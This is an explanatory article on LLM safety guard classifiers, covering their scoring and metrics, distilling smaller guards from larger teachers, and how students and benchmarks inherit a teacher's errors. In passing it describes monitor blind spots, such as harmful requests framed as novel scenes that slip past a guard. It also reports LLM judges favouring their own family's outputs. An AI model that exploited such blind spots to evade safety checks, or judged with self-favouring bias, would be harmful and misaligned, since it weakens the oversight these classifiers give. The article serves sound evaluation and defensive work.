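# Existing safety classifiers as baselines and as teachers for smaller guard models

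## Guard models and the two uses of an existing one

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels a large language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe under a stated policy. Companies that run chatbots often use one guard to check what users ask and another to check the chatbot's replies. Most guards are themselves language models, which developers make by further training a general-purpose model on conversations with safety labels.

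Many guard models are free to download, so a team that wants a new one seldom starts from nothing. It can compare its new detector with an existing guard on the same test, or use the existing guard to label a large amount of text and train a smaller, cheaper model on those labels. Either way, the existing guard's errors may carry over into the new work.

### From prompt to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the design that many later guards copy. Meta's model receives a single block of text with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories, each with a description of what it allows and forbids; an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's; the conversation; and the answer format. The list of categories is the guard's taxonomy, which in the original Llama Guard had six entries: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal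 weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a program that has frozen on my laptop?" The guard processes the question together with the six categories, then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability the model gives to "unsafe" is the score. Suppose the score here is 0.12. If the developer has set the threshold, the score above which an item counts as unsafe, at 0.5, the question goes through. A more cautious developer using the same guard might set the threshold at 0.1, which would block the question, presumably under the violence and hate category.

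Some other guards score each category separately, and Inan and colleagues reduced such outputs to a single number by taking the largest score. Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, takes the policy as a plain yes/no question. Its score is the probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) scores a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, and stops the reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

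Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to decide how to count it, and that choice works like a threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 prompts. Qwen3Guard caught 84% of the unsafe prompts when "controversial" counted as unsafe, which put it first, and 47% when it counted as safe, which put it tenth. *PGuard* (2026) counts "controversial" as unsafe in its comparisons.

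### Counting the errors

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from outside any guard. Labels of that kind, which nobody derived from a model under test, are gold labels. The counts were as follows.

| | Verdict: unsafe | Verdict: safe |
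|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (5,761) | 4,241 | 1,520 |
| Harmless prompts (600) | 29 | 571 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that the guard flags anyway:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{4241}{5761}=0.736,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{4241}{4241+29}=0.993,\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{29}{600}=0.048$$

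F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.85$$

Precision is very high largely because nine in ten of the prompts were harmful. Real traffic is mostly harmless. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would drop to about 13%, so most of the prompts the guard blocked would be harmless. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the mix of prompts in this way, so they are better guides to how the guard would perform in a product.

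Macro-F1 measures how well a guard assigns prompts to harm categories, not only whether it blocks or passes them. An evaluator computes F1 separately for each category and takes the plain average, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. On a subset of 1,176 harmful prompts, da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that the same guard's category scores ranged from 0.384 for illicit acts to 0.775 for physical harm, with a macro-F1 of 0.556. The 0.85 came from different rows, but most of the gap arises because a guard can recognize that a prompt is harmful and still assign it to the wrong one of seven categories.

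All these figures are measured at a single threshold, whereas AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers every threshold. Suppose a guard ranks four prompts from highest score to lowest, and their true labels are unsafe, safe, unsafe, safe. A strict threshold that flags only the top prompt gives a precision of 1 and a recall of one half. Catching the second unsafe prompt means flagging three prompts, which raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to two thirds. Weighting each precision by the recall gained at that step gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1. The measure needs a probability, so Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4 or for Microsoft's Azure moderation service, which returned only labels or severity grades.

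Whatever the metric, a classifier's score depends partly on the taxonomy used to label the test set. On the test set that Inan and colleagues labelled with their own categories, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. OpenAI's service scored 0.035 in that set's guns and illegal weapons category, most likely because it had no such category. On OpenAI's test set, which uses OpenAI's categories, the two scored almost the same, with 0.847 for Llama Guard and 0.856 for OpenAI's service.

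Teams that compare guards handle this mismatch differently. *UniGuard* (2026) reduces every label set to safe and unsafe. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted category scores, so they left out ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, whose categories they judged a poor fit with their own.

### From comment filters to guards

The earliest tools of this kind were built for comment sections. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, insulting, threatening and so on. OpenAI later offered a moderation service with eleven categories. Inan and colleagues criticized such tools as guards for chatbots because they did not distinguish a user's request from an assistant's reply, they enforced one fixed policy, outsiders could not retrain them, and they used small models.

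Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 in response to those complaints. The model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Meta trained it on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by its in-house red team. Llama Guard 3 followed in 2024. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, it covers eight languages and uses the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium, instead of Meta's own six categories. Llama Guard 4 was released on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025).

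WildGuard also detects whether a chatbot has refused a request, and several recent guard models, including Shieldstral, accept a policy that the customer writes.

The guards below turn up most often as the existing model in other people's studies. The list includes newer releases from the same developers.

| Guard | Developer | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1B, 8B | 2024 |
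| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7B | 2024 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2024 |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2B to 8B | 2024; version 4.1 in April 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | April 2025 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 2025 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 8B | 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B, 120B | 2025 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4B | June 2026 |
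| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3B | August 2026 |

The date for Granite Guardian 4.1 comes from a third-party directory, LLMReference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*, and the date for Nemotron 3.5 comes from NVIDIA (2026).

Older guards stay in use long after their successors appear. *UniGuard* still compares itself with Llama Guard 3, and using the older version may not weaken the comparison much. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and the 8B Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 73%, compared with 67% for Llama Guard 4. The smallest Qwen3Guard beat both, at 85%. Llama Guard is therefore a familiar baseline for new detectors, but not an especially strong one.

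### Why smaller guards

Most open guards in 2026 have between half a billion and 12 billion parameters. ShieldGemma's largest version and gpt-oss-safeguard are much larger, and *Paved with True Intents* (2026) includes both among its baselines, with gpt-oss-safeguard at its full 120 billion parameters. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning-based approach does especially well where high-quality, explainable labels matter more than speed. Those conditions fit offline labelling better than live chat.

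In a live chat, the user waits while the guard checks each message. Memory is the first obstacle to running the guard on a phone. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, list the 8B Llama Guard 3 at 14.9 GB, which is too large. Their compressed version takes 0.4 GB and produced its first token within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Android phone.

Guard models also add delay. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues timed small classifiers on a six-core desktop processor with no graphics card. A model with 66 million parameters took a median of 24 milliseconds per request, and one with half a billion took 128. They did not time the 8B guard on that machine, but they cite earlier work reporting that guards of its class take seconds per request on such hardware.

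Da Cruz Filho and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, after reducing the model's numerical precision to make it fit, and got 3.4 verdicts per second. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would need four such cards running around the clock, and more if it also checked the replies.

Long conversations increase the computation a guard needs because it has to process the history as well as the latest message. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) measured about 3,000 tokens per conversation on a test of multi-turn attacks. Kim kept the guards at full size but retrained them on a list of only the user's turns, which shortened the input to about 175 tokens. Compared with training on full conversations, this raised Qwen3Guard's recall from 55% to 94% but lowered Llama Guard 3's from 75% to 24%. A more common way to reduce computation is to use a smaller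 model, which usually learns from a larger guard.

### Baseline, reference and teacher

A study can use an existing guard in three ways, which papers do not always distinguish. As a baseline, the guard takes the same test as the new model, and their scores are compared. As a reference, it provides the verdicts that count as correct when other models are scored. As a teacher, it provides training targets for a smaller model, the student, in a procedure called distillation. The target can be a hard label, which is the verdict alone ("safe", for the frozen laptop program), or a soft label, which is the probability behind the verdict (0.12). The choice of label changes the loss function used to train the student.

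da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B in two of these capacities and took care to avoid the third. They first ran candidate guards on the gold labels and picked this one because it had the best macro-F1 and the fewest false alarms. It then labelled roughly 97,000 training prompts, and it appears again in the results as the model that the students have to match. It never labelled the test set. If it had, as the paper points out, every score would have measured agreement with the teacher and not with the truth.

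Fedorov and colleagues likewise list Llama Guard 3 8B as both teacher and baseline, although their introduction names Llama Guard 2 as the teacher.

Existing models often supply a benchmark's reference labels, which is easy to overlook. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, 67,521 of the 79,331 labels are Perspective API scores with a threshold of 0.5. These include the labels for every safe item, so each false positive in their results is a disagreement with Perspective. Wu and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of three large language models, and used human annotators only when none of the models in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. One of the three models, Qwen3.5-Plus, comes from the same developer as the Qwen3Guard models being tested.

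One guard could fill all three roles at once. A team could use Llama Guard 3 to label its training prompts and, to save money, its test prompts, then report Llama Guard 3's own score for comparison. That score would be a perfect 1.0, because the guard's outputs would be checked against labels it had produced itself.

The same mistake has different effects depending on how the guard is used. Suppose the guard had scored the frozen-laptop question 0.81 and flagged it. If the guard is a baseline, the test correctly counts this as one false positive. If the guard is the reference, a better detector that lets the question through is wrongly scored as missing a harmful prompt. If the guard is the teacher, the question goes into the training set labeled "unsafe", and the student learns from that label.

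## Theory: what a student learns from an imperfect teacher

A student trained on the mislabelled laptop question may repeat the mistake, depending partly on the loss function but mostly on how the teacher labelled other prompts that the student represents similarly.

### The distillation loss

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, distilled Llama Guard 3 with a widely used two-part loss. For training item $i$, let $p_i$ be the teacher's probability that the item is unsafe, $q_i$ the student's probability, and $c_i$ the label in the dataset (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Training adjusts the student to minimize

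$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(c_i,q_i)\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of items and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},\qquad \mathrm{BCE}(c,q)=-c\log q-(1-c)\log(1-q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the student and teacher give the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, grows as the student's probability moves away from the dataset label. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the dataset label counts; Lee and colleagues used 0.5.

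For a single item, a little calculus shows that the loss is lowest at

$$q^{*}=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,c$$

so the student's target is a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the dataset label. Suppose the teacher gives the laptop question 0.81 and a human annotator has labelled it safe. With $\lambda=0.5$ the target is 0.405, below the usual threshold, and the human label has overruled the teacher. But many training prompts have no human label. For their machine-written prompts, Lee and colleagues filled in $c$ with the teacher's own verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Here that would make $c=1$ and raise the target to 0.905, which is more confident than the teacher was. The second term only protects against the teacher's mistakes if its labels come from somewhere else.

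### Temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and added a setting called temperature. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference $d$ between the logits matters:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

If the teacher's logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than its logit for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88 at temperature $T=1$ and 0.62 at $T=4$. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability approaches 1 and the soft label becomes a hard one, which worked best for Lee and colleagues. The student uses the teacher's temperature during training and $T=1$ afterwards. At high temperatures, the gradients from the soft labels shrink by a factor of about $1/T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiplied the soft-label term of the loss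 by $T^2$ to keep it in balance with the hard-label term.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives a reason for raising the temperature that applies less well to guards. With many classes, a large model might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a far smaller chance of being a 7, with the order reversed for another 2. These tiny probabilities show which digits look alike, and a higher temperature makes them large enough to learn from. A two-class guard has only one wrong answer, so its soft label conveys only how sure the teacher is. Raising the temperature also can't correct a wrong verdict, because dividing the logit difference $d$ by $T$ moves the probability towards 0.5 but never across it.

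Soft labels can still help by reducing noise. Suppose that 70% of a group of very similar prompts are unsafe. Hard labels for these prompts are a mix of ones and zeros, and the student needs many of them to estimate the 0.7. A well-calibrated teacher gives 0.7 every time. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) attributes this argument to Menon and colleagues, who concluded that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, not necessarily the most accurate one. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) likewise bounds the student's error using the mean squared gap between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. If a teacher gives 0.05 to every prompt in a blind spot, its labels are consistent but still wrong.

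### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 unsafe prompts and misses 200 of them, so its recall is 80%. The student trains only on the teacher's hard labels.

If nothing the student can represent predicts which 200 of the 1,000 unsafe prompts the teacher missed, the student learns to give every prompt a probability of about 0.8 of being labeled "unsafe". At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 1,000 prompts, so its recall is 100%, compared with the teacher's 80%.

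Now suppose the 200 missed prompts share a recognizable form, such as a harmful request framed as a scene in a novel. The student learns to classify this form as safe. It gives those prompts a probability near 0 and the other 800 a probability near 1, so its recall stays at 80%.

The literature on noisy labels puts both cases into one formula. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, write the probability that an input $x$ receives the label 1 as

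$$\tilde\eta(x)=\eta(x)\,\big(1-\rho_1(x)\big)+\big(1-\eta(x)\big)\,\rho_0(x)$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that a prompt like $x$ is unsafe, $\rho_1(x)$ is the chance that the labeller misses an unsafe prompt like $x$, and $\rho_0(x)$ is the chance that it flags a safe one. A student with enough data and capacity fits $\tilde\eta(x)$. In the scattered case, $\eta=1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$ for every prompt, so $\tilde\eta=0.8$. In the novel-scene case, $\rho_1=1$ for the 200 prompts and 0 for the rest.

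Cannings and colleagues proved a condition under which the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. For prompts that are certainly unsafe, the condition is that the teacher misses them less than half the time, $\rho_1(x)<\tfrac12$. With a threshold of 0.5, **the student therefore learns the label the teacher gives most often to each kind of prompt the student can tell apart.** This can make the student worse than the teacher. If the teacher misses 60% of the novel scenes, the student learns to score them 0.4, which is below the threshold, and misses them all.

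The same holds for false alarms. If a teacher flags one in ten harmless prompts at random, the student learns to give each harmless prompt a score of 0.1 and flags none of them.

The teacher's mistakes are more likely to change the student's decisions on borderline prompts. Suppose 60% of the prompts in a group are unsafe, and the teacher misses a fifth of those, scattered across the group, but never flags a safe one. The student learns a probability of $0.6\times0.8=0.48$, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so it lets the whole group through even though most of it is unsafe. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would fix this. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad class of label noise preserves the ranking of inputs even when it shifts the probabilities. But the proof doesn't cover a type of unsafe prompt that the teacher always misses. The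 student scores those 200 novel scenes like harmless prompts, so no threshold separates them.

A teacher's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will get wrong. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explicitly assumes that the noisy label is informative at every input, not just right on average.

### What the student can represent

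A guard that always chooses its most likely answer makes the same mistake each time it gets the same prompt. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that such errors aren't really noise. Errors can therefore be called "scattered" only relative to a particular student.

Their experiment with film reviews illustrates this. The teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, by putting all its weight on those two words, and then it repeats every mistake. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text, and it couldn't fit the rule perfectly. On negative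 reviews the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%. On positive reviews the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so the same student corrected its teacher on one class and not on the other. (The student's figures are the worst of five runs.)

Paraphrases account for the difference, on their theory. If a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases, a student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong. For a student that is fully consistent across paraphrases, and under some further conditions, their bound for each class is

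$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement with teacher}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate and $c$ (no longer the dataset label) measures how strongly paraphrasing connects the correctly labelled texts to the mislabelled ones. They estimated $c$ at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. For positive reviews the bound is $0.29+0.33\times0.25\approx0.37$, which is above the teacher's own error and so promises no correction. For negative reviews a tighter version of the bound gives 0.05, well below the teacher's 0.11. *Trust Functions* (2026) sums up recent theory in much the same way: students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct these.

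Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact rule for a simpler setting, with squared error and a linear student that learns the closest fit it can represent:

$$\text{teacher's error}=E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{student's error}=E_{\text{in}}+M$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent, and the student inherits all of it. $E_{\text{out}}$ is the rest of the teacher's error, which the student doesn't inherit. $M$ is the part of the truth that the student can't represent, so this error would remain even with perfect labels. The student beats the teacher whenever $E_{\text{out}}$ is larger than $M$. In one of their examples, teachers with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

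A smaller student therefore filters out more of the teacher's mistakes but also loses more of what the teacher gets right. Real guard models are neither linear nor trained on squared error, so the equations help explain the mechanism but can't predict how large either effect will be.

Much of this theory is about large students learning from small teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones often outperformed them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, which could let a student with 60% accuracy reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. Guard distillation usually goes in the other direction, from teachers with billions of parameters to students with a few hundred million, and a small student probably has less knowledge of its own to add.

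Some mechanisms don't require a bigger student, though. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three. The student may have learned useful features from broader pretraining, which favours large students. It may also be trained with a stronger penalty for complicated solutions than its teacher was, or with a penalty that suits the task better, and either can help a small student too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) adds early stopping to the advantages that earlier theories assumed, since training may stop before the student has absorbed all of the teacher's errors.

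### Where the rule breaks down

The figure of 0.8 is an average, which a student can learn only from enough similar prompts. Suppose the student in effect judges each prompt by a majority vote of the teacher's labels on the most similar training prompts, and the teacher missed each of those independently with a 20% chance. With one neighbour, the student is wrong 20% of the time, like the teacher. With five, it is wrong about 6% of the time, and with 25, less than 0.1%. The student improves on the teacher least for rare kinds of harm, which have few examples in the training set.

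*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed simple neural networks with plenty of data and found that the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but that further training could make the student worse again.

Some learning methods don't average out label errors, even with unlimited data. Cannings and colleagues simulated a problem with nine times as many items in one class as in the other, then flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines still converge on the best possible error rate in this setting, but linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, does not.

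A student also has to extrapolate to kinds of input that its teacher never labeled. Hinton and colleagues tested this by removing every 3 from the digits they used for distillation. The student then made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. After they raised one parameter, the student's bias towards answering "3", the student recognized 98.6% of the threes. The soft labels on other digits had evidently conveyed what a 3 looks like. When they distilled on 7s and 8s alone, the error rate was 47.3%, or 13.2% after a similar adjustment. A guard's two-class labels carry much less such information, so a team that queries its teacher only with short English prompts shouldn't expect the student to match the teacher on long prompts or in other languages.

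The mix of prompts matters as well as the range. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data with a minority group. For a guard model, this group could be prompts in a less common dialect. The student's advantage over its teacher shrank as the group's share of the teacher-labelled data moved away from its share of the teacher's own training data.

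Labels from other sources can correct a teacher's blind spot if they cover it and are weighted heavily enough. Suppose the teacher gives a harmful novel scene a score of 0.05 and a human has labelled it unsafe. If the human label has weight $\lambda=0.5$, the student's target is 0.525, just high enough to flag the scene. With $\lambda=0.2$, the target is 0.24, which is too low to flag it. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft ones. That makes sense when the teacher is nearly always right, but a weight chosen for average accuracy could leave a blind spot in place.

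Without any clean labels, no method can guarantee a good student. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, without strong assumptions about the data, the worst-case error stays proportional to the average noise rate. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the teachers' outputs are identical but the best way to weight the teachers is reversed, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which weighting is better. A modest number of clean labels can, because they are needed only to choose between the candidate students.

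### Fidelity and accuracy

A student's fidelity is its agreement with its teacher, and its accuracy is its agreement with the correct labels. Three possible students of the teacher that missed 200 of 1,000 unsafe prompts show how much the two can differ.

| Student's behaviour | Agreement with teacher | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every verdict | 100% | 80% |
| Flags all 1,000 prompts | 80% | 100% |
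| Repeats the 200 misses and adds 200 of its own | 80% | 60% |

The last two students have the same fidelity, and only gold labels can tell the good one from the bad one.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity as the share of test items on which student and teacher choose the same class. When they distilled an image classifier into a student with the same architecture, the two agreed on less than 80% of the test set, even with the most training data they tried. With little data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and the student's accuracy fell as fidelity rose. A perfect copy can't outperform the original, so the student's advantage came entirely from disagreeing with the teacher. With a stronger teacher, an ensemble of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly as fidelity rose.

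Limited capacity can't explain the low agreement, since the student and teacher had the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to optimization, the process of adjusting the student's parameters. In a test with a smaller network, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the training data after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. When they started the student's parameters partway towards the teacher's, agreement reached almost 100%. They also saw low agreement in a text classifier.

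*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) qualifies their conclusion. On small datasets, it found a strong positive correlation between a student's fidelity and how much it gained from distillation, although fidelity never reached 100%. The two findings are compatible if the teacher is much more accurate than a student trained on the data alone could be, because most of what the student copies is then correct.

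High agreement is also weak evidence that a student learned from its teacher. A model with 75% accuracy and an unrelated one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of items because both are often right. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a second student distilled from a different teacher, and the second student often agreed with the first teacher almost as much. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests this more directly by measuring agreement separately on the items the supervisor got wrong. The students' overall agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means they had copied some of its errors.

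*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) proved that a student's true error can rise while the gap between student and teacher stays the same. This happens when a task depends on a factor the teacher can't represent and the influence of that factor grows. A developer who monitors only the distillation loss would miss the problem. When a student fails because it is too small, the loss stays high and a larger student may help. But a larger student can't fix what the teacher is missing, because it only copies the teacher more faithfully, so the labels have to change.

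## Theory: what it means to score one detector by another's verdicts

When a flawed guard labels the test set, its mistakes change the detector's score but not the detector itself. Whether the score rises or falls depends on how many of those mistakes the detector shares.

### A perfect detector with a mediocre score

If 100 of 1,000 prompts are unsafe, and the guard that supplies the reference labels has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the guard flags 75 of the unsafe prompts and 45 of the 900 safe ones, 120 in all. A perfect detector flags only the 100 unsafe prompts. The guard flagged 75 of those, so the perfect detector has an apparent recall of 75/120 = 62.5%, an apparent precision of 75/100 = 75% and an apparent F1 of 0.68. An exact copy of the guard scores 1.0 on all three.

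The 0.68 is really the guard's own score. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of prompts that two models flag,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

and swapping $A$ and $B$ changes nothing. Scoring a perfect detector against the guard therefore gives the same F1 as scoring the guard against the truth. Precision and recall trade places: the guard's true recall is 75% and its true precision is 62.5%.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they test a new diagnostic against an older, imperfect one. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the general formulas for two tests whose errors are independent given the truth. Here that means that the guard misses the same share of the unsafe prompts that the detector catches as of those it misses, and likewise for false alarms on safe prompts. Let $\pi$ be the share of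 prompts that are unsafe, $r_g$ and $f_g$ the guard's recall and false-positive rate, and $r_d$ and $f_d$ the detector's. The share of prompts that both models flag is

$$o=\pi\,r_g r_d+(1-\pi)\,f_g f_d$$

and the detector's apparent scores are

$$\text{apparent recall}=\frac{o}{\pi r_g+(1-\pi)f_g},\qquad \text{apparent precision}=\frac{o}{\pi r_d+(1-\pi)f_d}$$

A detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has a true F1 of 0.87 and is clearly better than this guard, but the formulas give the detector an apparent F1 of 0.60.

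Against an imperfect reference, even recall depends on how many of the prompts are unsafe. The perfect detector's apparent recall is 94% if half the prompts are unsafe, 62.5% if one in ten are, and 13% if one in a hundred are, because the guard's false alarms then far outnumber its correct flags. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was right on 80% of each class and a reference that was right on 90%. With one item in ten positive, the classifier appeared to get 79% of negatives right, close to the true 80%. Sherwin's formula gives an apparent recall of only 50% for the same simulation.

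### When the errors overlap

A student's errors are not independent of its teacher's. The overlap then has two extra terms:

$$o=\pi\,(r_g r_d+c_1)+(1-\pi)\,(f_g f_d+c_0)$$

Here $c_1$ is the covariance between the two models' verdicts on unsafe prompts and $c_0$ is the covariance on safe ones. Both are zero when the errors are independent and grow as the two models make more of the same mistakes. The detector's true accuracy doesn't depend on either term, but its apparent recall and precision rise with both.

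A hypothetical student flags 110 of the 120 prompts its teacher flags, and of those 110, 70 are unsafe and 40 are safe. It also flags 10 prompts that the teacher lets through, 5 unsafe and 5 safe. In total it catches 75 unsafe prompts and raises 45 false alarms, so it is exactly as accurate as its teacher.

| Detector | True F1 | F1 against the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Independent, 90% recall and 2% false-positive rate | 0.87 | 0.60 |
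| Independent, as accurate as the guard | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Student of the guard | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Exact copy of the guard | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The student gets credit for 40 false alarms because its teacher raised them too, and the 20 unsafe prompts that both models miss don't lower its score. An independent detector loses points when it correctly disagrees with the guard. Each unsafe prompt that only it catches counts as a false positive, and each of the guard's false alarms that it avoids counts as a miss. A team that used the guard's labels to compare these five detectors would rank the copy first and the student second.

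A detector can get an inflated score without being a near-copy of the reference. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a reference test that finds half of all cases and never raises a false alarm. A new test that truly finds 80% of cases appears to find 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the two tests' results on sick patients have a correlation of 0.4. Foody found that even a classifier no better than a coin toss can get a fairly high score when measured against a reference that shares its errors.

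### Judges that are related to what they judge

Models can share errors without one having trained the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined language models used as judges to grade other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Judges also understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, just as the guard understates the accuracy of the perfect detector.

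Adding more judges only partly solves this, because judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the shared errors were ignored. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, specialised judges made mistakes on the same cases as language models, so the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Wu and colleagues labelled their guard benchmark by a majority vote of three language models, which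 corrects one model's mistake only when the other two don't share it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a case closer to distillation, in which the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. They then had the three original models judge which student in each pair answered better.

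Their leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o prefers its student's answers 60% of the time and Gemini prefers that same student's answers 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of the two judges' excesses. Since both judges evaluate the same answers, one student being better wouldn't alone produce a positive score.

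With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is common but not universal. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the data.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
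| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

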